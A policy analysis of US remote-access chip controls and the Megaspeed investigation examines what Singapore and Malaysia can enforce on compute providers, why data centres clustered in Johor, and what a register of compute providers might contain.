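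Providers in South-East Asia object to the cost and to what they see as unequal treatment. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a two-tier system in which Singaporean companies need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to favour American customers and operators without links to China. Builders working for the American companies should suffer less.

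The main argument for the exemption is that the US government can give orders to an American parent company and penalise it directly. That makes the exemption easy to enforce but doesn't show that a Singaporean provider is more likely to let chips disappear. The analyst Ming San Soong, quoted in Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom*, expects longer licensing and customer checks for data centres that rely on Chinese AI customers or "opaque GPU-as-a-Service arrangements". An independent provider with clear records may face a shorter delay but will still wait longer than an exempt competitor.

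Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and exploring with American officials how to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. They added that Singapore doesn't condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' export controls. Malaysia has separately announced that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Beijing condemned the restrictions and promised to take the "necessary steps" to protect its interests.

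The United States has also given governments a reason to cooperate. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export control status. This threat may persuade a host country more than the rule itself, since import restrictions could hurt exporters outside the data centre business.

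Critics also say the rule is incomplete. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* cites analysts who found drafting errors and noted that Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States. The analysts added that the large American cloud companies are unlikely to risk serving Chinese competitors. Smaller American providers have less to lose, and because the 2024 proposal was not finalised on time, section 744.24 gives them no equivalent duty to find out who owns a foreign customer.

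### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items, including through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS would no longer need to connect a rental to a shipment or transfer of chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* adds that the bill would bring some foreign use of chips located in the United States under export controls, which could close the gap left by section 744.24.

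The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. The Senate version, S. 3519, has two Republican and two Democratic backers, including Tom Cotton, who asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the President's signature. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

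Limits on remote access may become law sooner through a different bill. Leah Fahy of the research firm Capital Economics expects Congress to include further limits on China's remote access, along with mandatory chip tracking, in the annual defence bill due in December 2026.

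## What can the countries of registration and hosting do?

American officials need local permission to search Megaspeed's office in Singapore or count its chips in Malaysia. Neither country enforces American export controls, but both have laws that a chip smuggler would probably break.

Singapore is well placed to find the paperwork for AI chips but not the chips themselves. In early 2025 Nvidia attributed about 22% of its revenue to Singapore, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns* (2025). Around the same time, a minister told Parliament that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1%. Malaysian officials can inspect the data centres where the hardware runs, but the company that signed for it may be foreign.

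### Singapore prosecutes the false statement

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in a statement on 12 November 2026 that the country does not enforce unilateral export controls, meaning those that another country imposes on its own authority. Singapore expects companies to take such controls into account, but failing to do so does not by itself carry a penalty.

In March 2025, Singapore's home affairs and law minister, K. Shanmugam, explained that lying in Singapore about where servers will end up is a crime there, according to AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips*. For example, if a Singapore company promises Dell that it will use some servers itself when it has already found a buyer abroad, prosecutors can charge it with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual. They have to prove that the promise was false and dishonest,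 but not that the servers reached China.

This approach doesn't work against a company that tells the truth. A provider that openly describes itself as a cloud business and rents its chips to Alibaba hasn't deceived anyone, even if BIS thinks the sale of those chips needed a licence.

### The server-fraud charges

An anonymous tip-off led the police to raid 22 locations on 26 February 2025, as CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reported. They charged three men the next day. The case has since grown to five people and six companies.

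| Accused | What the police allege |
|---|---|
| Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Jenny Lim, officers of the Aperia group, and three Aperia companies | Told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers |
| Li Ming and the company Luxuriate Your Life | Told Super Micro that the company would keep its servers and lease them out |
| Shi Bingzhe and the companies Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Acquired 917 servers from Aperia International with reasonable grounds to believe they came from fraud |

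The charges against Li concern hidden control as well as hidden users. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Li told Super Micro that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, but investigators established that he controlled it. He is also accused of helping another company's director neglect their duties. Police can evidently investigate who runs a company when they have a suspect, documents and a local offence.

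They also seized about S$1 million in bank accounts and blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. They say Wei bought the bungalow partly with S$38 million from the alleged fraud.

It is unclear how many of the 917 servers held advanced AI chips. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* values the servers at just over US$100 million, or roughly $109,000 each. Eight chips at the average price Megaspeed paid would cost about $272,000, so some of the servers may have been ordinary ones. The authorities do not claim that all 917 contained Nvidia chips.

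No court has yet reached a verdict. Aperia denies the allegations against its companies, according to The Edge Singapore, and Shi's lawyer says he is cooperating. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. None of the announced charges involves Megaspeed, and the police have not said where the servers ended up.

### What the Megaspeed inquiry needed from abroad

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. The companies had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers then went somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations. Singapore already had the declarations, but to check them the police needed suppliers' records from the United States and shipping records from Malaysia and any later destination.

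The United States was already investigating Megaspeed, and BIS had visited its Malaysian data centre in September 2024. But the ministry says Singapore first learned of American interest in the company on 24 June 2025, when BIS carried out its check with Alice Huang present. The two friendly governments had therefore been investigating the same company separately for at least four months.

Singapore police interviewed Huang that day and impounded her passport, which they kept for eight months. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed offences over the server declarations. *MHA*, in the Malay-language newspaper Berita Harian, attributes this to the limited information received from the United States and elsewhere. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the declarations were true.

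Huang received a stern warning, which is not a conviction, for giving the police information about her role that the ministry said she "knew to be inaccurate", according to iTnews' *Singapore says US offered limited help in its probe*. The police could establish this without foreign help. She got her passport back on 26 February, left Singapore the same day and is barred from returning. She reportedly lives in Beijing now, so Singapore has little prospect of questioning her again.

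The inquiry into Megaspeed and six people continues. None of the six has been in Singapore since it began, so the police have not been able to question them there.

The ministry complained in particular that Super Micro, an American server maker, had given "limited cooperation". Singapore raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and, from September, repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help. The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* reports that Super Micro disputes the complaint, saying it has engaged with every Singaporean request and that Megaspeed was never its customer. If Megaspeed was never a customer, Super Micro's files may matter mainly for the other companies under investigation, or for servers that Megaspeed obtained through a middleman.

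American prosecutors may also have been protecting a case of their own. In March 2026 they charged a Super Micro co-founder and two other men, but not the company, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China.

### Malaysia controls chips on the way out

Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips. Since July 2025, however, it has required a trade ministry permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export, re-export or tranship high-performance US AI chips, or to move them through the country. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* adds that giving customs false information about such goods is a serious offence under a separate law.

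The New York Times traced 200-odd shipments of chips that reached Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's main Malaysian subsidiary, between June 2024 and June 2025. If any of those chips left Malaysia before July 2025, they did not need the new permit, although a false customs declaration would still have been illegal. Customs officers therefore have to find out whether any chips left, and when.

The government quickly changed its public position in November 2026. On the 10th, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation. On the 12th, he said that if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law" would apply, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day, his ministry announced that it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. The ministry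 said that it had never cleared the company and that its visits to the data centres were routine monitoring. Malaysian police had been looking into the wider allegations since April 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *Jensen back as Nvidia CEO*. Neither the ministry nor the police have announced a finding.

Johari had a point about the law, because the permit rule applies when a chip leaves the country, and a customer in Hangzhou can use a chip in Johor without moving it. Malaysia also doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users. Industry sources quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, but the trade ministry has no customer data to check this. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to share certain customer information and to limit Chinese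 business to 49% of their services, so an American supplier had a stronger right to customer information than the host government did.

### Refusing service to the seven listed companies

On 24 November, the day after the US listing, the trade ministry said Malaysia's investment agency would advise data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. A host country can issue such advice much faster than it can prosecute. If the operators comply, Speedmatrix could lose its power and network connections without anyone having to prove that a chip went to China.

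The advice could also make the chips harder to trace, because a tenant that loses its data halls has to store, move or sell its servers. Inspectors would first need to record the serial numbers and check that the machines work, since the men charged in the Super Micro case allegedly used fake equipment to pass inventory audits.

Landlords also have to know which companies to refuse. The US list placed the Indonesian company PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, where another Megaspeed subsidiary has almost the same name. The investment agency has no record of the Indonesian company as an operator or tenant there. A landlord who searches the Malaysian register for the Indonesian company could find nothing and accept the tenant, or could turn away the Malaysian company by mistake. The Malaysian company could also argue that it isn't listed.

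Company names are unique within a single register at most. A list that gave each company's registration number and the register that issued it would prevent confusion between companies with the same name, but it would not show who owns them. MSFusion, also on the list, has its registered address at one of three units that a building directory in Johor assigns to Speedmatrix. MSFusion denies any equity link to Megaspeed. The Malaysian register is not enough to determine whether a link exists, because its record ends with a shareholder in the Cayman Islands.

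### The planned disclosure law

Malaysia is drafting a law that would require data centres to disclose where they are, who operates them, who their largest cloud customers are, how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law* describes this law as separate from the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, while other coverage treats them together. The Digital Ministry expects to table the data centre bill in 2027, if the government approves it. No draft of the disclosure rules appears to be public, so their details and penalties are still uncertain.

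In a written reply reported in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), Johari said the requirement will cover only chips subject to US export controls. He also said the ministry would collect customer information on an ongoing basis. Many operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, suggests a secure and confidential reporting system.

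Electricity data would help catch the simplest fraud. Johari said that some companies had rented space, imported chips and then shipped them out again without using them. A data hall that should contain thousands of working chips but draws almost no power is worth inspecting, although a new owner may just be slow to install them.

Power use is much less helpful if only some of the chips are missing. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 4,000 of them at full power draw 2.8 megawatts, not counting other equipment. If the tenant secretly removes 1,000, the remaining 3,000 can draw 2.1 megawatts. All 4,000 would draw the same amount at an average of 75% of their rated power, so an official reading the meter couldn't tell the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* makes a similar objection and concludes that reliable checks would require physical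 audits or a way to track individual chips. Johari has not said whether operators will have to report serial numbers or accept inspections.

### What could each government have learned alone?

Each government could have answered part of the Megaspeed question with its own powers.

| Question | Singapore alone | Malaysia alone | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the companies promise? | Export declarations and papers at the Singapore office | Speedmatrix's import declarations | Suppliers' sales files, mostly in the United States |
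| Are the chips still there? | Almost nothing | A physical count, with serial numbers | Nvidia's or the server maker's list of what it shipped |
| Did any leave Malaysia? | Almost nothing | Export records and permits | Import records from the next country |
| Who controls Megaspeed? | Ownership filings, bank records and interviews with anyone present | The names of Speedmatrix's directors and parent | Testimony from people in China; records from the British Virgin Islands and Hong Kong |
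| Who used the chips? | Contracts held by the parent company | Contracts and server logs held by Speedmatrix | Alibaba's account of its use |

The second question is probably the easiest to answer jointly. American officials could obtain the serial numbers of the chips sold to Megaspeed and give them to Malaysia, whose inspectors could check them against the machines in each hall. If a number were missing, customs officers would know which shipment to trace, though this would not prove smuggling, since the chip might be in Indonesia or at a repair shop. Singapore could then compare the results with Megaspeed's declarations.

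Between June 2025 and February 2026, at least one government could reach each main piece of evidence. US investigators had asked Nvidia for its sales records, Malaysia had access to the data halls, and Huang could not leave Singapore on her passport. No government has announced that it combined this evidence.

It is unclear which governments have asked each other for help. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked both Malaysia and the United States for information about the servers in the fraud case. In November 2026 the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his country had received no formal request from either government about Megaspeed. The statements could both be accurate if Singapore's request was informal or concerned other companies. Whether a request was formal matters to investigators because Malaysian ministers gave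 the lack of a formal request as one reason for not investigating Speedmatrix.

Nothing reported about Singapore's new data centre law would oblige a Singapore company to account for chips it keeps in Johor. The Digital Infrastructure Bill, which Parliament passed on 7 October 2026, will require licences for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*, its aims are energy efficiency, physical security and recovery from faults, fires and power cuts.

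### The case for limits on foreign enforcement

Malaysia's trade ministry describes its policy on other countries' unilateral controls in almost the same words as Singapore's. Part of the reason for this policy is sovereignty. If Malaysian courts punished breaches of American rules, BIS could in effect write Malaysian criminal law. BIS also changes its rules often. A Malaysian prosecutor bound to enforce American controls might have had to pursue the past rentals that BIS now regards as violations.

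In practice, Malaysia has adopted much of the American policy through its own law. Its permit applies to US AI chips, and the planned disclosure rule will cover only chips under US export controls. Johari has also offered to tell US officials which facilities hold particular chips if they ask. But Malaysia still decides whether to grant a permit or bring a case, and it can change its rules without American consent.

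Both governments also want investment, though of different kinds. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* in The Straits Times, the United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, at about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore at around RM38 billion each. A reputation for smuggling could drive away American investors, but a crackdown on Chinese customers would hurt Chinese investors. Bankers said in November that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington.

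Singapore has more to lose as a place to register companies. Its ministers regularly describe it as a trusted business hub, and in January 2025 US lawmakers proposed strict licensing for countries that failed to stop shipments to China. Prosecuting fraud lets Singapore protect that reputation without telling Chinese companies that they are unwelcome.

The governments also point out that BIS can list a company because it poses a significant risk, while a criminal court in Singapore or Malaysia needs proof of a particular offence. The United States' listing of Megaspeed therefore doesn't contradict Singapore's decision, nine months earlier, that it couldn't prove a case against Huang. Singapore can fairly add that American officials wanted stricter enforcement but sent it little of the information it had asked for.

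Malaysia's version of this argument is weaker. Johari said on 10 November that there was no "credible evidence or a formal request" to justify an investigation of Speedmatrix. But a government that doesn't ask data centres who their customers are, or require a permit when chips arrive, will rarely find such evidence on its own. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, thinks stronger oversight could help Malaysia attract investors who want a secure location. He also wants the country to build domestic demand for AI data centres so that it depends less on Chinese customers.

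## Do compute providers settle where oversight is weak?

Malaysia and Singapore both have to consider that stricter rules could send data centre investors elsewhere. The seriousness of that threat depends on what the investors would have to move. They can engage in jurisdictional arbitrage by registering a company elsewhere, which takes days, or by running the chips elsewhere, which can take years.

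### Moving a company and moving a data centre

Megaspeed changed its parent company quickly. According to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), Tan Yong Pong became a director of the newly formed Swiftdata on 31 October 2023 and joined Megaspeed's board less than two weeks later. Setting up a Singapore company costs a few hundred dollars in official fees and doesn't require moving any servers.

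Suppose Tern, the invented BVI company, wants to take its 4,000 chips out of Malaysia. If they are H100s, they fill 500 servers that draw about 5 megawatts before cooling. Tern has to find a hall elsewhere with that much spare power and fast network connections. The chips earn nothing while they are in crates. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, a month without customers would cost:

4,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 = $5.76 million

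Tern would also need a Malaysian export permit and perhaps an American licence. It could replace its BVI shareholder with a Cayman one without asking either government.

Owners of buildings are even less mobile. In The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith says that an operator that loses a major customer may still have to pay for reserved power, construction and loan interest. The Straits Times reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament in October 2026 that data centres would have to pay for contracted electricity even if they didn't use it.

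Where a compute provider is registered affects who can read its ownership records, how governments tax its profits and whether a chip seller considers it Chinese. The location of its data centres affects the price of power, the distance to users, the licences needed to ship chips there and what local officials can ask about customers.

A stricter jurisdiction is sometimes more useful to a provider than the laxest one. A seller may be more suspicious of a buyer from the British Virgin Islands than of one from Singapore, so an owner who wants both privacy and respectability can buy through a Singapore company owned by an offshore one. Megaspeed had that structure for most of 2023. California suited Aivres, even though American officials have the most power there, because its purchases there weren't exports.

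### Chinese companies in Singapore

Khaleej Times reports that Chinese companies have set up in Singapore in recent years to reduce the risks from US-China tensions, a practice known as "Singapore-washing". The article describes companies in general and gives no figures, so it doesn't establish how many compute providers have done this.

Megaspeed is a poor example of a provider moving to where oversight is weak. Khaleej Times reports that the company was already in Singapore in 2015, under the name 7Road International, seven years before the first chip controls. It stayed registered there when its owner and business changed in 2023.

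DayOne, a data centre company based in Singapore, is a better example. It used to be GDS International, the overseas affiliate of the Chinese group GDS. It changed its name in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. Its investors now include SoftBank's Vision Fund, the American investment firm Coatue and the financier Ken Griffin, and it closed a $4.5 billion funding round in June 2026.

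DayOne had political reasons to separate from GDS. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the consultant Jimmy Goodrich called it a red flag that GDS, "still a Chinese company", was operating across the street from a large Nvidia cluster in Malaysia. An independent company could expect fewer objections from American customers and regulators. But a fast-growing business also needs a lot of capital, and selling shares to foreign investors is a normal way to raise it. Hindustan Times gives no motive for the separation.

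DayOne and Megaspeed both began as overseas companies of Chinese groups, then took new names and new shareholders. DayOne's new investors are well known and can answer questions about their stakes. Megaspeed's only shareholder is a company owned by a man whom reporters couldn't find. An official checking whether DayOne has really left its old group, GDS, would need to find out how many votes GDS kept and whether it can still choose directors. GDS is listed, so its published accounts are a good place to start.

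DayOne's buildings stayed where they were after the separation, and it still has Chinese customers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, remains its biggest customer, according to NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*. A company can therefore become much less Chinese on paper while doing largely the same business in the same place. But this is a single case with an uncertain motive, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

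### Who operates data centres outside the United States?

The widest survey of operators' nationalities is Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 data centre projects. They searched 193 countries in mid-2024 and found projects in 123 of them. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute" projects such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed the original news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand and recorded nothing directly from the AI summaries.

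This method probably favours projects that somebody wanted to publicise. A private company that quietly fills a rented hall with servers may never appear in an article about sovereign compute. The dataset's total of $360 billion in investment also combines planned and existing projects.

Richardson and colleagues assigned each operator to the country of its headquarters. They checked each company's role by hand and didn't count a company as an operator if it only supplied money or hardware.

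| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, including those in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other companies operating in their home country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The figures are rounded. American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for almost half of the investment, so their average project is about four times as large as the average for the rest. Chinese companies' projects outside China account for only 1% of the investment. Richardson and colleagues write that foreign companies operate about 53% of the total, but that figure appears to include Chinese companies inside China. Without them it is about 49%.

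The study estimates that the United States could claim jurisdiction over 76% of the world's computing capacity. It starts with an estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil and adds 48% of the remainder:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

This assumes that a dollar of investment buys the same amount of computing power everywhere and that the 775 projects are typical. The 54% comes from a market report on hyperscale data centres, the very large sites used by big cloud companies, so it may under-represent smaller providers.

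The figure is rough, but it suggests that the US government could use American companies to control many chips already running abroad. American companies were the only identified operators, by investment, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. Most other governments have few companies abroad to direct, so they have to rely on their power over sites at home.

A customer who wants to avoid American operators can still find one from another country. Avoiding American technology would be harder, because every AI project in the dataset with chip information used American-designed chips.

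### What hidden owners would do to these figures

The study records named operators but doesn't trace their ultimate owners. It would probably count Megaspeed's Malaysian business as "other foreign" because the parent is Singaporean. Or it might not include the business at all, because the business rents space in other companies' buildings.

One such company could visibly change the figures. Megaspeed's imports of at least $4.6 billion equal about 1.3% of all the investment in the dataset, while the combined share of "other foreign" operators rounds to zero. Most of Megaspeed's chips arrived after Richardson and colleagues had finished collecting data, so their absence isn't an error, but it means the study provides little evidence about the recent growth of specialised AI clouds in South-East Asia.

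The starting list of Chinese operators has 12 companies, including ByteDance and Inspur, but not GDS. The researchers could still have added GDS by hand wherever they found it. If they had repeated the search in 2026, they would have had to classify DayOne as Singaporean or Chinese, and it would have counted as Singaporean based on its headquarters.

Reclassifying the named third-country operators would barely change the investment shares, because those operators account for so little of the investment. The 36% with no identified operator could change the shares far more, although neither American nor Chinese companies are likely to run all of it. If Chinese companies secretly did, their share would rise from 5% to 41%, and if American companies did, theirs would rise from 48% to 84%.

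If an American operator had a hidden Chinese owner, the United States could still give the company orders, but the company's records would be less trustworthy.

### Why did Johor grow so fast?

NDTV says the 2022 chip controls "spawned an ecosystem" of South-East Asian companies that give Chinese technology firms remote access to chips. Loans to data centre companies in Asia and the Pacific rose from almost nothing to more than $49 billion after the start of 2023. BIS also treats the controls as a cause, since it presented its November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from getting round them through data centres in third countries.

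The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls, and set off a rush to build data centres worldwide. Some of Malaysia's growth also came before the controls. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment there at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Singapore stopped approving most new data centres between 2019 and early 2022 because of the land and power they used, which gave operators a reason to build across the strait in Johor.

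Knowing who the customers are should help separate the causes, because the controls gave only Chinese companies a reason to run advanced chips abroad. Several industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90% of Johor's computing capacity. In ChinaTalk, the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had been adding around 3 gigawatts over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

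But a source familiar with DayOne told The Straits Times that TikTok accounted for less than 40% of the company's 2.3 gigawatts of bookings and used the space for ordinary processors, not AI chips. Controls on AI chips wouldn't explain that demand. A video service with many users in South-East Asia has good reason to keep servers near them.

The same source said that four of DayOne's five largest customers were non-Asian, including the American company Oracle. This doesn't establish who uses the machines, because DayOne could truthfully call Oracle a customer even if Oracle supplied the capacity to others. Patel suggested on ChinaTalk that Oracle's capacity in Malaysia was probably for ByteDance and other clients.

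Loan records have a similar weakness. According to The Business Times, the bank Natixis counted $48 billion in syndicated loans for South-East Asian data centres since 2023 and linked $3.6 billion, or 7.5%, to projects with Chinese owners and tenants. That seems low, because Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance among others, is seeking a single loan of $6.6 billion. Natixis may be using a narrow definition, or may not count Chinese companies that rent through a third party.

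| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | Chinese companies rent AI chips abroad that they can't buy at home | They did so on a large scale, and losing access is now delaying their models |
| Power and land | Companies of many nationalities build where both are available | American and other foreign companies also use Johor; operators reserve power well ahead of demand |
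| Nearby users | Ordinary cloud and video services grow along with AI | TikTok reportedly uses ordinary processors there |
| Tax | Providers choose places that leave them more profit | Malaysia offers incentives, but nothing published separates their effect from the others |

The controls explain why a Chinese company would put its best chips outside China, but not why it would choose Johor. Until November 2026, a provider could also import them into Thailand or Japan without a destination-based licence. Johor's power, land and closeness to Singapore are more convincing reasons to choose it.

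Malaysia's lack of customer disclosure rules may have helped attract compute providers, but the United States had no general rules of this kind in force either. Malaysia was also not an easy place to build. Richardson and colleagues found reported setbacks, such as delays and cancellations, in 30% of Malaysian projects, compared with 12% of all projects in their dataset. Across the dataset, the most common causes were political or regulatory problems and shortages of money, energy, staff or chips.

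### What has changed since November 2026?

The effects of the new rule on remote access suggest that Chinese companies did not rent computing power in South-East Asia mainly because electricity was cheap. If they had, they could have responded to the restriction on American chips by running their models at home for somewhat more money, but several have reported serious delays. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that the developer Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next main model, and that Moonshot AI warned that major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Tencent also expects the rule to affect its training schedule.

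This is the best evidence that American rules had been moving Chinese demand abroad. The companies have a motive to exaggerate the damage, because they want the US government to relax the rules, but they also have a motive to play it down to reassure investors.

Some of the money is now going back to China. Tencent is considering moving as much as half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware, including rentals, to domestic suppliers. One source told AsiaOne that the company had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. None of the three has settled the amounts, and Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand.

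In South-East Asia, the first effect has been on loans. Zankore, an Indonesian AI cloud, signed a loan facility of up to $3.1 billion in September but hasn't drawn on it. Its lenders are asking whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia and whether Zankore can rent them out remotely. One bank has declined to underwrite a $372 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that serves Alibaba. Lenders' decisions can stop a project before any government inspection takes place.

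Data center operators are also choosing their tenants more carefully. Bridge removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, nine months before the US listing. DayOne has told lenders that it will end its contracts with Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to Hindustan Times. Speedmatrix rents 18 megawatts from DayOne, enough for about 14,400 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling. It would have to find that capacity elsewhere while the Malaysian government is advising operators not to accept Speedmatrix as a tenant.

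If a provider that depends on Chinese customers left Malaysia for a country outside the five, it would escape only the five-country licence requirement, because the 12 million TPP limit would still apply. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also restored licence requirements for many other countries it considers sensitive for reasons such as national security or missile technology.

No provider is publicly known to have moved its chips to another country because of the November rule, which is less than three weeks old. PaleBlueDot, a Californian AI cloud, is seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea, outside the five countries, that would serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. That plan was public in September, so it can't be a response to the rule. Some lenders are already asking whether the site needs a licence.

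The rule could even lead companies to put their headquarters where enforcement is stricter. Because American groups are exempt from the five-country licence, an independent Singaporean company now has a reason to find an American parent. It would get faster deliveries, but American officials would have more power over it.

Forecasts for the region differ widely. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told The Straits Times that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia may never be built. Johor's investment chief, Lee Ting Han, expects some delays but no widespread cancellations. Recent totals don't show which forecast is right, because they mostly reflect earlier decisions. DayOne, for example, doubled its financing for Johor to 30 billion ringgit in October (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

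### Is there a race to the bottom?

Chinese companies' use of rented chips isn't an example of a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules one after another because companies leave, or threaten to leave, for somewhere laxer. The Chinese companies were using a gap in American law, and Malaysia didn't have to relax its rules to let them.

No published evidence shows countries weakening their compute rules one after another to compete for providers. Good evidence would start with a government that dropped or weakened a duty on compute providers and cited a rival country's rules as the reason. Customs and power records would then have to show more providers moving to that country than power prices and tax could explain. A second government would then have to weaken its own rules.

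Malaysia has instead been tightening oversight, with an export permit for AI chips and planned disclosure rules. On 18 November 2026 Johari told operators that they must comply with American rules and that those unprepared to do so "should not operate in Malaysia". American pressure explains much of this. A host country that ignores it may lose its supply of chips, which would hurt more than losing a few providers to a neighbour.

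Governments have loosened some rules, but competition to attract providers doesn't seem to be the cause. The US Treasury defended its cuts to the ownership register as relief for small businesses. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after protests from industry and allied governments. This shows that companies can lobby successfully against a compute rule, though the United States has since adopted a stricter one on remote access.

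A government might also avoid writing a rule because it fears losing investors, which would be much harder to detect. Malaysia may have asked data centres so little about their customers because it feared driving investors away, or because a ministry was slow to see the problem. Letters from operators threatening to leave, or cabinet papers discussing such threats, would help distinguish between these explanations.

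## Could a register of compute providers work where local rules are lax?

Understanding Megaspeed required ownership records from Singapore and the British Virgin Islands (BVI), a loan filing from Malaysia, customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, and sales files from the United States. A register of compute providers would bring these facts together in one entry, which the provider would have to keep up to date. But a government with lax rules may neither require the provider to register nor check what it files.

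### What an entry would contain

The table shows what a full entry might hold for Tern, the invented BVI company with 4,000 chips in Malaysia.

| Field | Tern's entry | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Name, BVI company number | BVI Registrar |
| Beneficial owners | Each person's name and stake, and every company or nominee in between | BVI authorities, banks |
| Site | Address of the hall, name of the landlord | Landlord, Malaysian inspectors |
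| Chips | 4,000 H100s, with serial numbers | The supplier's records, a physical count |
| Operator | The Singapore team that controls access to the servers | Staff, system logs |
| Large customers | The Turkish developer, 4,000 chips | The contract, Turkish authorities |
| Lenders and prepayments | Anyone with a claim on the chips or a large deposit | Banks, registers of security interests |

Most proposals do not include the last field, but without it an entry for Megaspeed could have listed every owner correctly and still left out the money from Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary.

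Open Ownership's *Connecting ownership data* suggests a short common list of ownership fields, based on a small survey of people who use ownership data. They most wanted the company's name and unique number, the owner's name and at least part of their birth date, the size and type of the stake, and any companies between the owner and the company. Countries would also have to agree on a threshold for reporting owners.

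The provider would report changes as they happened. A few days' delay might be acceptable for a new shareholder, but the provider should give notice before moving chips, since a cargo plane can take them to another country overnight.

Some proposals would also log what each customer does with the chips. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a log with little detail gives weak guarantees, because someone could disguise one large job as several small ones. A register of providers could leave out customers' chip use and still help identify owners.

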